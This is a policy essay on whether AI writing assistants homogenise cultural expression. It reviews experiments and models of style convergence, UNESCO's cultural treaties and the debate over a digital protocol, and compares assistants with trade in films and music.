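The length and variety of an assistant's suggestions can also affect what people write. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of gender bias in suggested words, reports from earlier research that longer suggestions may have more influence on the opinions people express. It also cites an experiment by Padmakumar and He in which the similarity of people's essays depended on how diverse the assistant's suggestions were. This suggests that an assistant with more varied answers could do less harm.

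### When AI ideas add variety

Doshi and Hauser's 2024 study of creative writing was influential early work on this question. *Generative AI and the Homogenization Trap*, by Culture Futurist, reports that AI help improved individual writers' work in the study, especially for those who had struggled before. The study's title states that AI also "reduces the collective diversity of novel content", meaning that the writers' work as a group became less varied.

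Later findings are mixed. Liu Xia describes a study of more than 400,000 scientific articles, in which authors published more after ChatGPT's release and their articles became more alike in content and style. In Burtch's study of contest code, by contrast, only the wording converged. Some brainstorming experiments found that people's ideas became more alike, and others did not.

The clearest contrary result comes from *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2024), in which 844 volunteers from 48 countries suggested creative uses for everyday objects, such as a tyre. Before answering, each person saw example ideas. In one condition, all the examples came from earlier participants. In the others, a few or many came from ChatGPT, and these were either labelled as AI ideas or left unlabelled. Each new answer became an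 example for later participants in the same condition, so ideas could spread through a chain of 20 people.

People who saw many AI ideas gave more varied answers as a group than people who saw only human ones. The effect was 0.31 with labels and 0.26 without, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means the distances between answers were always larger in the AI group. Seeing only a few AI ideas had a much smaller effect or none. The answers were no more creative on average, according to a program trained on human ratings.

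In chains where people saw only each other's ideas, their answers became more alike as the chain went on. This did not happen in chains with many AI examples, probably because ideas from outside the chain interrupted the copying.

This is compatible with the other experiments because the comparisons differ. Agarwal and colleagues compared people who had AI suggestions with people who wrote alone, so the assistant could only add a common influence. Ashkinaze and colleagues compared people who saw AI ideas with people who were already influencing each other. Their participants also didn't ask a model for help. They saw its ideas among other people's, much as someone might come across AI text on a website. An assistant may therefore add variety to a close-knit group whose members tend to copy each other, and reduce it among people who would otherwise have worked separately. It could also do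 both at once by bringing the same new ideas to many groups, but the experiment didn't test for that.

Liu Xia writes that more and more people deliberately avoid words and sentence patterns that sound like AI because they fear readers will think a machine wrote their text. If many people do this, the phrases an assistant uses most could go out of fashion as quickly as they came in. But the article gives no figures, and Röttger and colleagues' participants rarely changed the text even when a notice warned them about its effects. People who all avoid the same phrases may also start to sound alike in a different way.

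Alberto Acerbi, a cognitive anthropologist at the University of Trento whom Liu Xia also cites, argues more broadly that globalisation has reduced some large-scale measures of diversity, such as the number of languages, but that new cultures keep emerging on a smaller scale. On this view, studies that follow a fixed list of features will tend to find a loss, because they can detect old differences fading but may miss new ones, such as the slang of an online community. This is a fair criticism of studies like Sourati and colleagues', which track the spread of a few scores, but it doesn't show that the new variety is as large or as valuable as what disappears.

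### Shared and personalised assistants

Experiments that last an hour can't show what years of use would do. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, approach the question with a mathematical model. It represents a person's style as the share of the time they use each of a fixed set of features, such as particular words or sentence structures. Each writer has a preferred style, r, which never changes, and uses an assistant with style q. Over time, the writer's actual style, p, settles at

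p = (1 − λ)r + λq

where λ is the pressure to conform, from 0 (none) to 1 (total). The pressure might come from employers, reviewers or readers who reward the assistant's style.

Suppose Asha prefers to use contractions such as "don't" 90% of the time and Ben 10% of the time. They share an assistant that uses them 20% of the time, and λ, the weight of the assistant's rate in their final writing, is 0.75. Asha ends up at 0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 20 = 37.5%, and Ben at 17.5%. The gap between them shrinks from 80 percentage points to 20. If λ were 1, the gap would disappear.

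Next, suppose the company retrains the assistant on what its users write. If everyone feels the same pressure, the model predicts that retraining will change the style people converge on without reducing variety further. The assistant's style moves to the average of its users' preferences, here 50%, and Asha and Ben settle at 60% and 40%, still 20 points apart.

A personalised assistant learns partly from its own user. If each assistant takes 80% of its training from its user and 20% from the population as a whole, the equations give 75% for Asha and 25% for Ben, a gap of 50 percentage points.

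| Assistant | Asha | Ben | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 10% | 80 |
| Shared, with a fixed style | 37.5% | 17.5% | 20 |
| Shared, retrained on users' writing | 60% | 40% | 20 |
| Personalised (80% from the user) | 75% | 25% | 50 |

Röttger and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Readers' impressions of a writer changed about half as much when the assistant worked from the writer's own paragraph as when it had only a number. But people may not choose the assistant that best preserves their style. When the researchers selected AI drafts to reduce unwelcome changes, users accepted the text less often.

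Thejaswi and colleagues also let writers choose how much to conform. A writer gains from clear, conventional prose but ignores the value that a distinctive style has for other people. Writers may therefore conform more than is best for everyone.

*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) presents another model, which distinguishes people who use AI to complement their own work from people who use it as a substitute. The paper examines when heavy reliance on AI could reduce variation enough to slow cultural innovation, and proposes selection between groups as a safeguard.

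Thejaswi and colleagues tested their model on simulated data, so the results show what follows from its assumptions but don't forecast how much diversity will fall. The model covers style but not ideas. Its writers influence each other only through the assistant, and they can't invent new expressions because the set of features is fixed. The model therefore excludes the process that Acerbi expects to keep renewing diversity.

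It may also be too optimistic because it assumes that people's preferences never change, so Asha would go back to using contractions 90% of the time if the assistant disappeared. If years of use changed what sounded right to her, the gap between her and Ben would keep shrinking under a shared assistant, even if the pressure to conform were moderate. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to follow the same people for years and regularly ask them to write without help.

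## Whether UNESCO's treaties cover conversations with an assistant

If years of using AI assistants did make people from different cultures write or think more alike, governments that wanted to respond would probably look first to the treaties they already have. Under Article 3, UNESCO's 2005 Convention applies to the policies of the states that have joined it, and does not directly regulate films or conversations. The practical question is whether a government could justify funding an assistant in a minority language, or setting rules for the assistants its citizens use, as protecting the diversity of cultural expressions.

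### Three conversations and the 2005 definitions

Article 4 of UNESCO's text defines "cultural content" as the "symbolic meaning, artistic dimension and cultural values" that come from or express a cultural identity. Cultural expressions are expressions that have this content and result from the creativity of "individuals, groups and societies". Cultural activities, goods and services are those that "embody or convey" cultural expressions, "irrespective of the commercial value they may have".

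That last clause matters because people don't buy an assistant's replies individually. Many users pay nothing, and most of the others pay a monthly fee. Under the clause, a song that relatives sing at a wedding can be a cultural activity just as a concert can, so a conversation isn't excluded just because nobody bought it. To be covered, though, it must still embody or convey a cultural expression.

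The definition also depends on how someone is using a good or service at the time. An assistant could therefore count as a cultural service when it retells a folk tale but not when it repairs a spreadsheet.

Suppose a woman asks an assistant for a ghazal, a poetic form common in Persian and Urdu, for her parents' anniversary. The poem has an artistic dimension and belongs to a tradition, so it clearly has cultural content. It results partly from her creativity if she supplied memories, rejected two drafts and rewrote the ending. Whose creativity it expresses is much harder to say if she typed one line and kept the first answer.

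Next, a man asks how much money to give at a cousin's wedding. The answer depends heavily on cultural values but has no artistic dimension. Article 4 joins meaning, art and values with "and", and leaves open whether an expression needs all three. A strict reader would exclude the advice, but a more generous one could argue that "groups and societies" created the custom and that the assistant conveys it, even if the assistant creates nothing.

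Finally, an employee might ask an assistant to correct an email to a manager. The email has a human author but usually little cultural content, unless conventions of politeness count. Yet Agarwal and colleagues found that differences between Indian and American writers shrank most clearly in emails. The treaty may therefore be least useful for the kind of text that converged most in that experiment.

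| Request | Cultural content | Human creativity | Is the result a cultural expression? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poem | Clear | Depends on the user's contribution | Probably, if the user shaped it |
| Wedding advice | Values but little art | In the custom, less clearly in the reply | Arguable |
| Corrected email | Usually slight | The employee's | Probably not |

### Output without a human author

Article 4 doesn't explicitly require a human author, and its drafters had little reason to consider the matter in 2005. But the definition would be too broad if everything a model writes counted as a result of the creativity of "societies" on the grounds that the model learned from text by millions of people. Machine-written spam would count as well, and a government that filled its radio stations with synthetic songs could claim to be promoting cultural expressions.

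The parties can clarify such points in operational guidelines, which explain how to apply the treaty. The treaty recognises that cultural goods are both economic and cultural, and the guidelines UNESCO published for the digital environment in 2017 extend this recognition to expressions "produced with digital tools". That wording covers a poem someone typed on a computer, but it is less clear that it covers a poem composed by a computer.

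A draft revision of the guidelines, which the parties were still discussing in 2026, distinguishes human cultural expressions from content "generated purely by" AI, which would not get the same protection. The International Federation of Coalitions for Cultural Diversity (IFCCD), a network of national groups that campaign for artists and cultural organisations, reproduces much of the draft, with its own amendments, in *Proposed Revision of the Operational Guidelines for the Implementation of the Convention*. Under the draft, a work would keep its cultural status if its creator had used AI as an aid. The ghazal that the woman reworked would therefore be a cultural expression, but the one she accepted unread would not.

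Many conversations fall between these cases, and the federation objects to UNESCO trying to define how much human involvement is enough. The federation fears that people will claim authorship of mostly generated work and compete with artists for public money.

The treaty could still cover assistants even if it excluded purely synthetic text. Under Article 4, cultural policies include measures "designed to have a direct effect on cultural expressions", including on how people create and get access to them. A rule about the suggestions an assistant offers writers would affect what people create, and a rule about the films it recommends would affect which films they find. On this basis, a government could regulate an assistant much as it regulates a television channel, without deciding whether the assistant's own words are culture.

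This is the stronger legal argument, but to make it the government would need to show that assistants influence what people write, watch or read, not only that their answers are similar. Most of the experiments on this influence lasted an hour or less.

Article 8 goes further and lets a party take "all appropriate measures" when the party itself determines that a cultural expression on its territory is at risk of extinction or under serious threat. It must report these measures to the treaty's committee. None of the experiments with assistants comes close to showing that an expression is dying out.

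Article 2 of the treaty also bars governments from using it to restrict human rights, including freedom of expression and people's ability to choose among cultural expressions. A government could not properly use the treaty to make every assistant repeat the official view of a territorial dispute, even if it described that view as part of the national culture.

### Living practices and the 2003 Convention

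The wedding question fits better under UNESCO's *Convention for the Safeguarding of the Intangible Cultural Heritage* (2003), which covers living practices that communities pass down between generations. Its definition of heritage names social practices and doesn't require anyone to identify an author or a work.

The 2003 Convention also comes closer to describing how a loss might happen, because it treats passing on customs as part of keeping heritage alive. People have usually learned how much to give at a wedding by asking a parent or an aunt, who might add why one side of the family gives more. If they ask an assistant instead, no local producer loses a sale, but the relative loses an occasion to pass the custom on.

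The treaty about the heritage of communities doesn't cover everything at stake, though. The slang of a new online community hasn't been passed down from an earlier generation, and few communities would register their way of asking for leave as heritage. The treaty also largely leaves out differences between individuals, which made up most of the variety missing from GPT-4o's morals in Wu and Piper's study.

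The larger difficulty is with the measures the treaty requires. Each party must identify the heritage on its territory with the help of the communities concerned, keep inventories of it up to date, and try to involve those communities in managing it. Recording a wedding custom in an inventory does not affect what an assistant tells a couple who ask. Involving a community in managing its heritage does not give it a say when a company in another country chooses training data. An inventory also records that a practice exists but not necessarily how many people follow it, so a slow decline could go unnoticed for years.

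Inventories could also help measure diversity. Rios-Sialer argued that the people affected should name the differences that count, and an inventory made with a community already lists some of them. A developer could use the entries as source material too, but a written entry fixes one version of a practice that people keep changing. Some communities also restrict who may learn certain songs or rites. The 2003 Convention asks states to respect such restrictions when they provide access to heritage, which is hard to reconcile with a program that answers anyone.

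Education is probably the treaty's most useful tool here. Parties must try to support teaching within the communities concerned, particularly for young people. This teaching would not change the assistant, but it would give people another way to learn about customs they might otherwise ask it about.

### What UNESCO has done about AI

The governments' work on AI has concentrated on the 2005 Convention. IFCCD reports that in December 2024 a group of 18 experts, charged with improving how the treaty works online, recommended an additional protocol, citing the "growing challenges posed by artificial intelligence (AI) systems". A protocol is a further treaty attached to the first and binds only the states that join it. According to the Coalition for the Diversity of Cultural Expressions (CDCE), a Canadian member of IFCCD, the parties responded in June 2025 by ordering more analysis of a protocol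 and other legal options. They also decided to update the guidelines to reflect generative AI. CDCE welcomed both decisions.

UNESCO convened a separate expert group on AI and culture, which published its report on 30 September 2025. ICCSD's *A New Expert Report from UNESCO Explores How AI is Transforming Culture* (2026), a reprint of UNESCO's own summary, lists three imperatives from the report. One is to counter "algorithmic homogenization and platform dominance" to preserve cultural pluralism and sovereignty. The phrase combines sameness and the power of a few suppliers, two concerns that the 2005 Convention's preamble makes easy to confuse. The experts were independent, so their recommendations do not bind any government.

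The report also warns about model collapse, in a passage quoted by the legal scholar Crismani (2025) in *The Risks of “Cultural Invisibility” in the Age of AI*. If developers increasingly train models on other models' text, the models may lose the ability to produce varied output, and cultures and languages already rare online may become rarer. Model collapse could make answers more alike even if no user adopted an assistant's style. To prevent it, Crismani would require developers to include human work of known origin in their training data. The article also proposes consent procedures for communities, public registers of the cultural data developers use, and a share of AI revenue for the cultural sector.

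Crismani also argues that biased models go against the treaty's principle that the cultural aspects of development are as important as the economic ones. But this is a guiding principle for governments, and the treaty places no direct duty on the companies that build the models.

The committee of states that oversees the treaty met in Paris from 17 to 20 February 2026. According to IFCCD, it agreed to recommend that the Conference of Parties adopt a protocol on the digital environment. It also allowed more time for the guidelines, which were due for further revision in the autumn. CDCE (2026) describes support for a protocol as near-unanimous and names the governments of Canada and Québec among the supporters. Both organisations had campaigned for a protocol. The summary in UNESCO's *Nineteenth session of the Intergovernmental Committee* (2026) mentions only that the committee reviewed the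 draft guidelines and a preliminary study of the legal options.

A binding text is still years away. The Conference of Parties is due to meet in 2027, and CDCE (2025) had already complained that the revised timetable put adoption of a protocol in 2029. States would then have to join the protocol before it bound them.

In France, the senator Catherine Morin-Desailly submitted a resolution in favour of a protocol on 24 July 2026. Morin-Desailly (2026), in *Proposition de résolution européenne visant à encourager l’élaboration d’un protocole additionnel*, warns of levelling and uniformity in cultural expressions and asks the French government to press the European Union to open negotiations. The protocol would have five aims:

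- more transparent recommendation systems and algorithms
- better access to local, national and culturally diverse works
- fair pay for creators and rights holders
- support for human and independent production
- full application of national cultural policies online

When the proposal went to the Senate's European affairs committee, it was one senator's text, not the Senate's position. Under the proposal, governments would also prevent synthetic content from replacing human expression and give human work priority in public funding. All five aims concern works, the people who make them or the policies that support them, and none directly addresses how an assistant answers a question about, for example, weddings.

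UNESCO has also joined CULTURAI, a research project on how AI is changing the cultural and creative sectors. The project has eleven partners and nearly €5 million from the European Union, according to Jambu (2026) in *Artificial intelligence and cultural cooperation*.

### What the cultural coalitions object to

The coalitions support a protocol but dislike much of the draft guidelines. IFCCD (2026) told the committee in February that no recent international framework contains binding commitments strong enough to address the problem. The European Coalitions for Cultural Diversity's *New ambition for cultural diversity and AI at UNESCO* (2026) urges the European Commission to take a leading role in work on a protocol and asks for the guidelines to be clarified and reworked.

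IFCCD objects most to a principle that would recognise creators' right to use AI in the name of artistic freedom. It wants the principle deleted because, it says, no such right exists in international law and a text meant to protect artists should not encourage the adoption of AI. It suggests that a right to *refuse* to use AI would do more for artistic freedom. According to Barone's *IAF Statements to UNESCO on the revision of the 2005 Convention*, the International Authors Forum, which represents writers' and visual artists' organisations, has concerns about the same principle but welcomes the overall direction of the revision. Morin-Desailly's proposal is closer to IFCCD's view, since it rejects any adaptation of the treaty that would encourage or normalise the use of AI in creative work.

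The federation's other demands are mostly about copyright and jobs. It wants AI companies to get authorisation for the works they use, pay for them and disclose them. It also opposes a provision on "ethical" use of AI for translation, dubbing and subtitling, because these are creative professions too. These priorities are understandable, since 79% of creators in a UNESCO report it cites see AI as a threat to their livelihoods. But paying every author in the training data would not necessarily make a model's answers more varied, and the model could still give everyone the same metaphor for time.

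The two concerns conflict over small languages. The draft encourages governments to support large language models in many languages, with good datasets for minority and Indigenous ones, and to include more cultural expressions from developing countries in training data. The federation objects that UNESCO would be promoting the products of a few private companies. It also insists that companies need the free, prior and informed consent of language communities, while the draft calls only for partnership. It reads the provision on developing countries as a copyright exception that would encourage companies to take works from those countries.

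More text might well help with some kinds of diversity. In Fernandez de Landa and colleagues' study, models mentioned more countries in languages that made up a larger share of a big web collection. But Davey and colleagues found more uniform answers in the languages that models translated better, so a larger dataset does not guarantee varied answers. A community could reasonably decide that the benefit is too uncertain to justify giving up control of its stories. It could also decide that it would be worse for its language to be missing from a tool its children use every day. Requiring consent would let each community choose, although it would be hard to settle who could give consent for a language with millions of speakers.

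### Which AI powers have joined

By February 2026, 160 states and the European Union were parties to the 2005 Convention. The United States, home to the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is not a party. It was one of two countries that voted against the treaty in 2005, while 148 voted for it, and in July 2025 it announced that it would leave UNESCO. China, where DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen come from, joined in 2007. France, the United Kingdom and Canada, which have smaller AI industries, are also parties.

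Parties can regulate the use of American assistants even though the United States is not a party. Article 6 concerns measures that a party takes within its own territory, so a party can regulate a service that an American company offers there, just as it can regulate an American film in its cinemas. The European Union is a large enough market that a company might change its product to stay in it.

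It matters more for decisions about training, because a company usually trains one model for the whole world and no party can use the treaty to oblige the American government to intervene. China's membership doesn't guarantee much either. Under most of the treaty, parties may act or should "endeavour" to do so, and the strongest outcome of a dispute is a conciliation proposal that the parties must consider in good faith.

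### What the usual tools would act on

The treaty's supporters had film and broadcasting policies in mind, and those policies target things an assistant may not have. The table compares the policies' usual targets with their nearest equivalents in an assistant.

| Tool | Usual target | Nearest equivalent in an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Quota | Screen time or broadcasting hours | The share of domestic works or sources in its answers |
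| Subsidy | The cost of making a film or book | Datasets, example answers and public models |
| Visibility rule | The place of domestic works in a catalogue | Which works it suggests, and in what order |
| Trade reservation | A state's freedom to favour domestic works | A state's freedom to apply such policies to AI services |

European countries introduced screen quotas after the First World War to counter a sudden influx of American films. Chiang (2007), in *The UNESCO Convention on the Protection and Promotion of the Diversity*, explains that the GATT, the main trade agreement after the Second World War, expressly allowed them. A similar quota could work when a user asks an assistant for a film, because films have a nationality on record.

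A quota on national references would work badly for advice or stories, because it would reward the kind of variety that models already produce most easily. A regulator could require half of an assistant's examples to be local, but most of the answers in Fernandez de Landa and colleagues' study already referred to a country where their language is official. The stories that Rettberg and Wigers collected would also meet the quota because of their national symbols, although their plots were nearly all the same.

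Subsidies are more flexible because a government can choose which stage of development to pay for. Most of the public money might go to digitising books and recordings, which would add to the text a base model learns from. The evidence on training suggests that example answers deserve at least as much attention, since models lose much of their variety when they are trained on them. A culture ministry could pay people from many communities to answer the same everyday requests and let any developer use the answers. But it couldn't make developers use them, and later training might make a model's answers more alike again. A public assistant could be trained on the ministry's examples, but it would have little effect unless people chose it over ChatGPT.

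Visibility rules, which policymakers call discoverability rules, require a service to make certain works easy to find. The draft guidelines come closest to covering assistants here, because they would extend this aim from platforms with recommendation algorithms to "conversational tools". A streaming service shows dozens of titles, so it can feature a local film without displacing the others. An assistant may name only three, so a rule that reserved one of them would change the answer much more. Users might also reasonably expect to know whether a suggestion reflects their request or a legal requirement. The rule would not affect conversations in which nobody is looking for a cultural work.

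Trade reservations affect other governments' legal claims, not the assistant. As Chiang explains, under the agreement on trade in services a state has to treat foreign audiovisual companies like its own only if it has made a specific commitment, and most states made none for that sector. It is uncertain whether this would protect a rule about assistants. A state that made no commitment on films may have made one on computer services, so a dispute could depend on whether an assistant is an audiovisual service or a computer service. The 2005 Convention would not settle such a dispute. Under Article 20, parties are to take the treaty into account when they interpret other agreements, but their rights and obligations under those agreements stay the same. Governments that want to stay free to regulate assistants would have to mention AI services explicitly in new trade deals. The United States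 has pursued trade deals with individual countries, including Chile and Singapore, partly to get around resistance to opening audiovisual markets.

The treaty's less prominent provisions on reporting and data sharing may suit assistants better than any of these. Parties report every four years on what they have done to protect diversity, and under Article 19 they agree to share data and statistics about it. So far, transparency proposals have concentrated on the works that companies train on and the algorithms that recommend works. A government could also ask companies to report how varied their assistants' answers are, by language, country and kind of request, and to let outside researchers check a sample. Officials would not have to decide what an assistant should tell people about weddings, and they would get some of the evidence they would need before trying anything stronger.

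## Where the comparison with traded cultural goods holds and where it fails

Governments that subsidise films or set film quotas usually rely on the economic argument that trade can drive out local work. Only some steps of that argument apply to AI assistants, which is one reason there is so little for subsidies and quotas to target.

### How a large market can drive out local films

Most of the cost of a film goes into making the first copy. Suppose a popular film draws a fifth of a country's cinema-goers and earns €5 from each. It earns €100 million in a country with 100 million cinema-goers and €5 million in a country with 5 million. A studio in the large country can spend €80 million on a film, make a profit at home, and then sell it in the small country for little more than the cost of the copies. Without that import, a local film made for €4 million in the small country would make a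 profit of €1 million. If the import takes half its audience, the local film loses €1.5 million, and its producer is unlikely to make another.

*Trade and Cultural Diversity* (Bisin and Verdier, 2014) surveys several formal versions of this argument. In one, by François and van Ypersele, everyone values blockbusters equally, but people differ in how much they like local films. A larger market makes it worthwhile for the blockbuster studio to spend more on special effects, and local films may then fail. A tariff on blockbusters can leave some people better off and nobody worse off. In another model, by Rauch and Trindade, film-makers everywhere draw ideas from earlier films, so a loss of variety now can make films worse later, even in the large country.

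Trade doesn't have to work this way. Ferreira and Waldfogel (2010), in *Pop Internationalism*, start from a simple model in which people like variety, tastes are the same everywhere and countries differ only in size. Then

share of country i's artists in any market = country i's GDP / world GDP

If music sales were proportional to the size of each country's economy, a country with 2% of the world economy would get 2% of sales everywhere, including at home. Artists from large countries can take more than their proportional share if audiences mostly agree on what makes a work good and bigger budgets make works better. This seems truer of special effects than of songs, since many people who love country music dislike rap however much is spent on it.

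### The same steps for an assistant

| Step | Films | Assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Most costs come first | Making the film | Training the model |
| Copies are cheap | Another print or stream | Another reply, which uses some computing time |
| A large home market helps | Ticket sales pay for bigger budgets | More users and more text in the main language |
| Exports take audiences | From local films | From relatives, friends, websites and local assistants |
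| Local production falls | Producers lose money and stop | People lose practice or stop passing customs on |

The comparison holds well for concentration in a few companies and countries. ChatGPT and Gemini, both American, receive 50% and 30% of American prompts. Those shares alone give an HHI of 3,400, well above the usual threshold for a concentrated market. The market is about as diverse as one with fewer than three equally popular assistants.

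However, more competition would probably add less variety to AI answers than it does to film. A new film company makes different films, but Davey and colleagues found that answers from different models were also more alike than answers from different people. Breaking up the largest companies would reduce the imbalance that worried UNESCO's member states, but it might not make the answers much more varied.

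AI developers depend less on a large home market than film studios do, because they can charge users abroad from the first day. Their advantage comes more from the amount of text in English and a few other languages. A small country can also download an open-weight model and adapt it without paying for the original training, while its film industry has no equivalent option. The adapted model may keep many of the original's tendencies, though, because some of its most common answers are already present in the base model.

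The argument fits least well when an assistant displaces advice from relatives. A film-maker who loses half the audience may go bankrupt, but an aunt can still give advice about wedding gifts if half as many people ask her. This kind of advice needs no minimum number of people asking, so it would decline gradually, and people could revive it as long as someone remembered the custom. The original argument still applies to websites and local newspapers that depend on advertising or subscriptions.

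A gradual decline would also be hard to see, because conversations with AI assistants have no titles, charts or nationality to start from. Ferreira and Waldfogel could measure trade in music because weekly charts exist. They collected 1.2 million chart entries from 22 countries and estimated sales from the rankings, counting a song at number five a fifth as much as the song at number one. They also looked up the nationality of 23,377 artists, which required some arbitrary rules. Rihanna, for example, was born in Barbados but counts as American because she made her first record in the United States.

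An AI assistant's replies usually have no individual price. When people pay extra to see a local film, the producer learns that they value it. A user who pays a flat monthly fee, or nothing, gives the company no such information about any particular reply.

### A product that can change for each user

A studio sells the same film everywhere, dubbed but with the same plot, because making a second version would cost nearly as much as making the first. An assistant writes each reply on request, and a reply about weddings in Lagos costs roughly as much as one about weddings in Lyon.

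The economics of copying therefore can't explain why assistants' replies are alike. The causes are how the assistants are trained and what users ask for, and both can change. A company that wanted its assistant to answer differently in fifty countries would need examples and reviewers from each one, which would be expensive but far cheaper than shooting a film fifty times.

Assistants already adapt to some extent by taking most of their examples from countries where the user's language is official. The adaptation can be shallow. In the children's stories that Bhatt and colleagues studied, only a small part of the vocabulary showed which country a story was for. The low cost of adaptation suggests that sameness is avoidable, but not that developers have avoided it.

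Unlike a film's audience, someone who asks an assistant for a poem can also help to make it, by supplying details and rejecting drafts. This can keep more of the user's own voice in the text, but most people in Röttger and colleagues' experiment left the assistant's version unedited.

### Imports that become part of local work

Films can influence how people talk only through what viewers remember and decide to imitate, but an assistant can put its words directly into writing that someone then sends under their own name.

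In trade terms, an AI assistant's suggestions are an import that becomes part of the local product instead of competing with it. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o's suggestions supplied about half of what the Indian participants wrote. A statistician who classified those texts by author, as Ferreira and Waldfogel did with songs, would record them all as Indian. The texts would therefore meet any quota on domestic content, even though the experiment found that they had become more like American ones.

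Sameness is also harder to see in assistants' replies than in films. When *Titanic* dominated European cinemas in 1998, the public knew it. People who were tired of it could look for another film, and cinemas could see from ticket sales whether many did. Someone who asks an assistant for a toast for a sister's wedding sees only one toast. The toast may be good, but the user learns that it is common only if another guest has heard it before.

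Without that information, users have little reason to ask for something different or try another assistant, and the company gets few complaints. Competition between companies then rewards the reply each person likes best on its own. This could leave everyone with less variety than they would choose if they could see all the replies together. A company could make the problem more visible without changing the model by telling users how common a suggestion is.

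People who watch the same film also get something in return. In a model by Janeba that Bisin and Verdier describe, cultural goods are worth more to each person when more people consume them, perhaps because people enjoy having them in common. If free trade leads everyone to the same goods, nobody is worse off than before. If each country remains divided, some people can lose. Two strangers who have received the same metaphor for time don't gain anything to talk about, because neither knows about the other's. (They may still gain if a common style makes their messages easier to understand.)

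### Lost income is a separate problem

Generated songs, scripts and images can also take sales away from human work. This is much closer to the original trade argument, which is about works competing in a market. UNESCO's report *Re|Shaping Policies for Creativity*, which covers more than 120 countries, projects significant income losses for artists by 2028, according to UN News' *Artists face steep income decline due to AI, UNESCO finds* (2026). The 24% in the title of ArtDependence's *Creators Face Revenue Losses of up to 24% by 2028* (2026) is the upper end of the forecast.

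The figure matches an earlier forecast from CISAC, an international confederation of authors' and composers' societies. Its *Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI* (2024) puts 24% of creators' revenue in music and 21% in film and television at risk by 2028. UNESCO may well have relied on that forecast.

The consultancy PMP Strategy made the forecast for CISAC's *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI* (2024) by estimating first how large the market for generated music and video would become, and then how much of creators' revenue that market would replace. It expected the market to grow from €3 billion to €64 billion in 2028.

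The result also depends on how often a generated work replaces a human one. Composers lose money when a café switches from licensed music to generated tracks, but not when someone generates a birthday song that nobody would have commissioned. CISAC's members have an interest in stricter rules, and its press release calls for them, so the percentages are better read as a warning about what could happen than as a neutral prediction.

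The forecast and its assumptions don't address how alike songs or answers are. Generated songs could take a quarter of composers' income and still be more varied than the songs they replace, and assistants could give everyone the same advice about weddings without reducing any composer's income.

Lost income could still reduce diversity because works have fixed costs to cover. If the local film in the example above lost 21% of its €5 million income, it would earn €3.95 million, slightly less than it cost to make. Works with small margins would probably disappear first, and many may come from small countries. But a total for all creators doesn't show which of them would stop producing work.

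### Did globalisation make cultures alike?

Whether the original concern about globalisation proved right gives some idea of how much to trust similar predictions about assistants. The case for that concern looks strongest for film. Ferreira and Waldfogel note that Hollywood films took 64% of cinema revenue in the 15 countries of the European Union in 2001.

In music, by contrast, domestic artists' share of consumption rose from less than 50% in the 1980s to almost 70% in 2007, according to charts that Ferreira and Waldfogel collected going back to 1960. American artists had 52% of sales between 2003 and 2007, but the United States also had 39% of the 22 countries' combined GDP. Sweden was the most successful exporter relative to its economy, with a share of trade 3.2 times its share of GDP, compared with 1.2 times for the United States. More internet access and more local MTV channels were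 associated with more domestic music.

The concern may still have been justified. France, Canada, Australia and New Zealand require radio stations to play domestic music, and Ferreira and Waldfogel think such quotas explain part of the recovery. Nobody knows what would have happened without them. The data also cover mostly rich countries.

A more basic problem is that the charts record who made the music, not what it sounds like. A French band that plays American-style rock counts as French, and Swedish singers often perform in English. Local artists could therefore win back their home market even as music in different countries became more alike. The same problem arises with AI-generated stories that are set among Norwegian fjords but follow a standard plot.

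The effect of technology on musical diversity can reverse. *Does digitization lead to the homogenization of cultural content?* analyses the sound of charting music in ten countries from 1990 to 2015. It finds that acoustic diversity fell when iTunes and then YouTube were the new way to distribute music, and rose significantly once streaming services such as Spotify arrived. On Spotify, the differences between the daily top 200 charts of 39 countries grew between 2017 and 2020, then levelled off. Variety, balance and disparity all increased. So a global platform can offer the same catalogue nearly everywhere without producing the same hits everywhere.

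The trend is not universal, though. *The Sound of Diversity* (Cuntz, Muscarnera and Sahli, 2025) examines iTunes charts from 17 countries for 2013 to 2022. The share of local music rose in Japan, Italy, Germany and South Africa and fell in the United Kingdom, Brazil, Spain, Belgium, Australia and Mexico. In France, the Netherlands and Switzerland, an earlier rise had slowly begun to reverse.

Outside music, Bisin and Verdier call the evidence on trade and culture inconclusive. For example, countries have become more alike in how much wine they drink relative to beer, but a study of French birth registers estimated that fewer than 5% of babies would have had different names without foreign media. Bisin and Verdier describe this effect as modest, while Ferreira and Waldfogel cite what appears to be the same research as evidence of substantial changes.

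### Two measures of national values

Values matter more than names for the claim that cultures are disappearing, and here too researchers have reached opposite results, in this case from the same survey. Maystre, Olivier and colleagues (2013), in *Product-based cultural change*, compared answers to the World Values Survey from around 1990 with answers from the early 2000s. Their main sample has 31 countries and 30 questions. For each pair of countries, they calculated the probability that one person picked at random from each would give different answers:

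D = 1 − Σ fᵢ(k) fⱼ(k)

Here fᵢ(k) is the share of people in country i who choose answer k. D generally fell, and it tended to fall more between countries whose trade with each other had grown more. *Product-Based Cultural Change*, an earlier version of the paper covering 79 countries, estimates that a one-standard-deviation increase in trade reduces the distance by 0.43 standard deviations.

Values diverged when measured differently and over a longer period. Between 1981 and 2022, the average answers of the 76 countries that took part in the survey more than once moved further apart on 27 of 40 questions. They diverged most on tolerance and personal freedom. The share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18%, while the share of Pakistanis rose from 32% to 49%. But neighbouring countries became more alike.

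The two measures differ in what they capture, as well as in the years, countries and questions they cover. Suppose that people in two countries are split 50–50 on a question, and that later 90% in both countries say yes. D falls from 0.5 to 0.18 entirely because individuals agree more, since the two countries have the same split both times. D therefore combines diversity within countries with diversity between them, while a comparison of national averages ignores disagreement within each country. People overall can agree more while their countries' averages move apart.

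A similarity score for texts by people from different countries is ambiguous in the same way, so it is less informative than Agarwal and colleagues' test of whether a program could still tell Indian writers from American ones.

### Why contact need not erase a custom

Bisin and Verdier offer an explanation of why differences can survive decades of trade and foreign television. Suppose people follow one of two customs, i or j, and let q be the share who follow i. Parents pass their own custom to a child with probability d. If they fail, the child copies an adult picked at random. Over time,

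rate of change in q = q(1 − q)(dᵢ − dⱼ)

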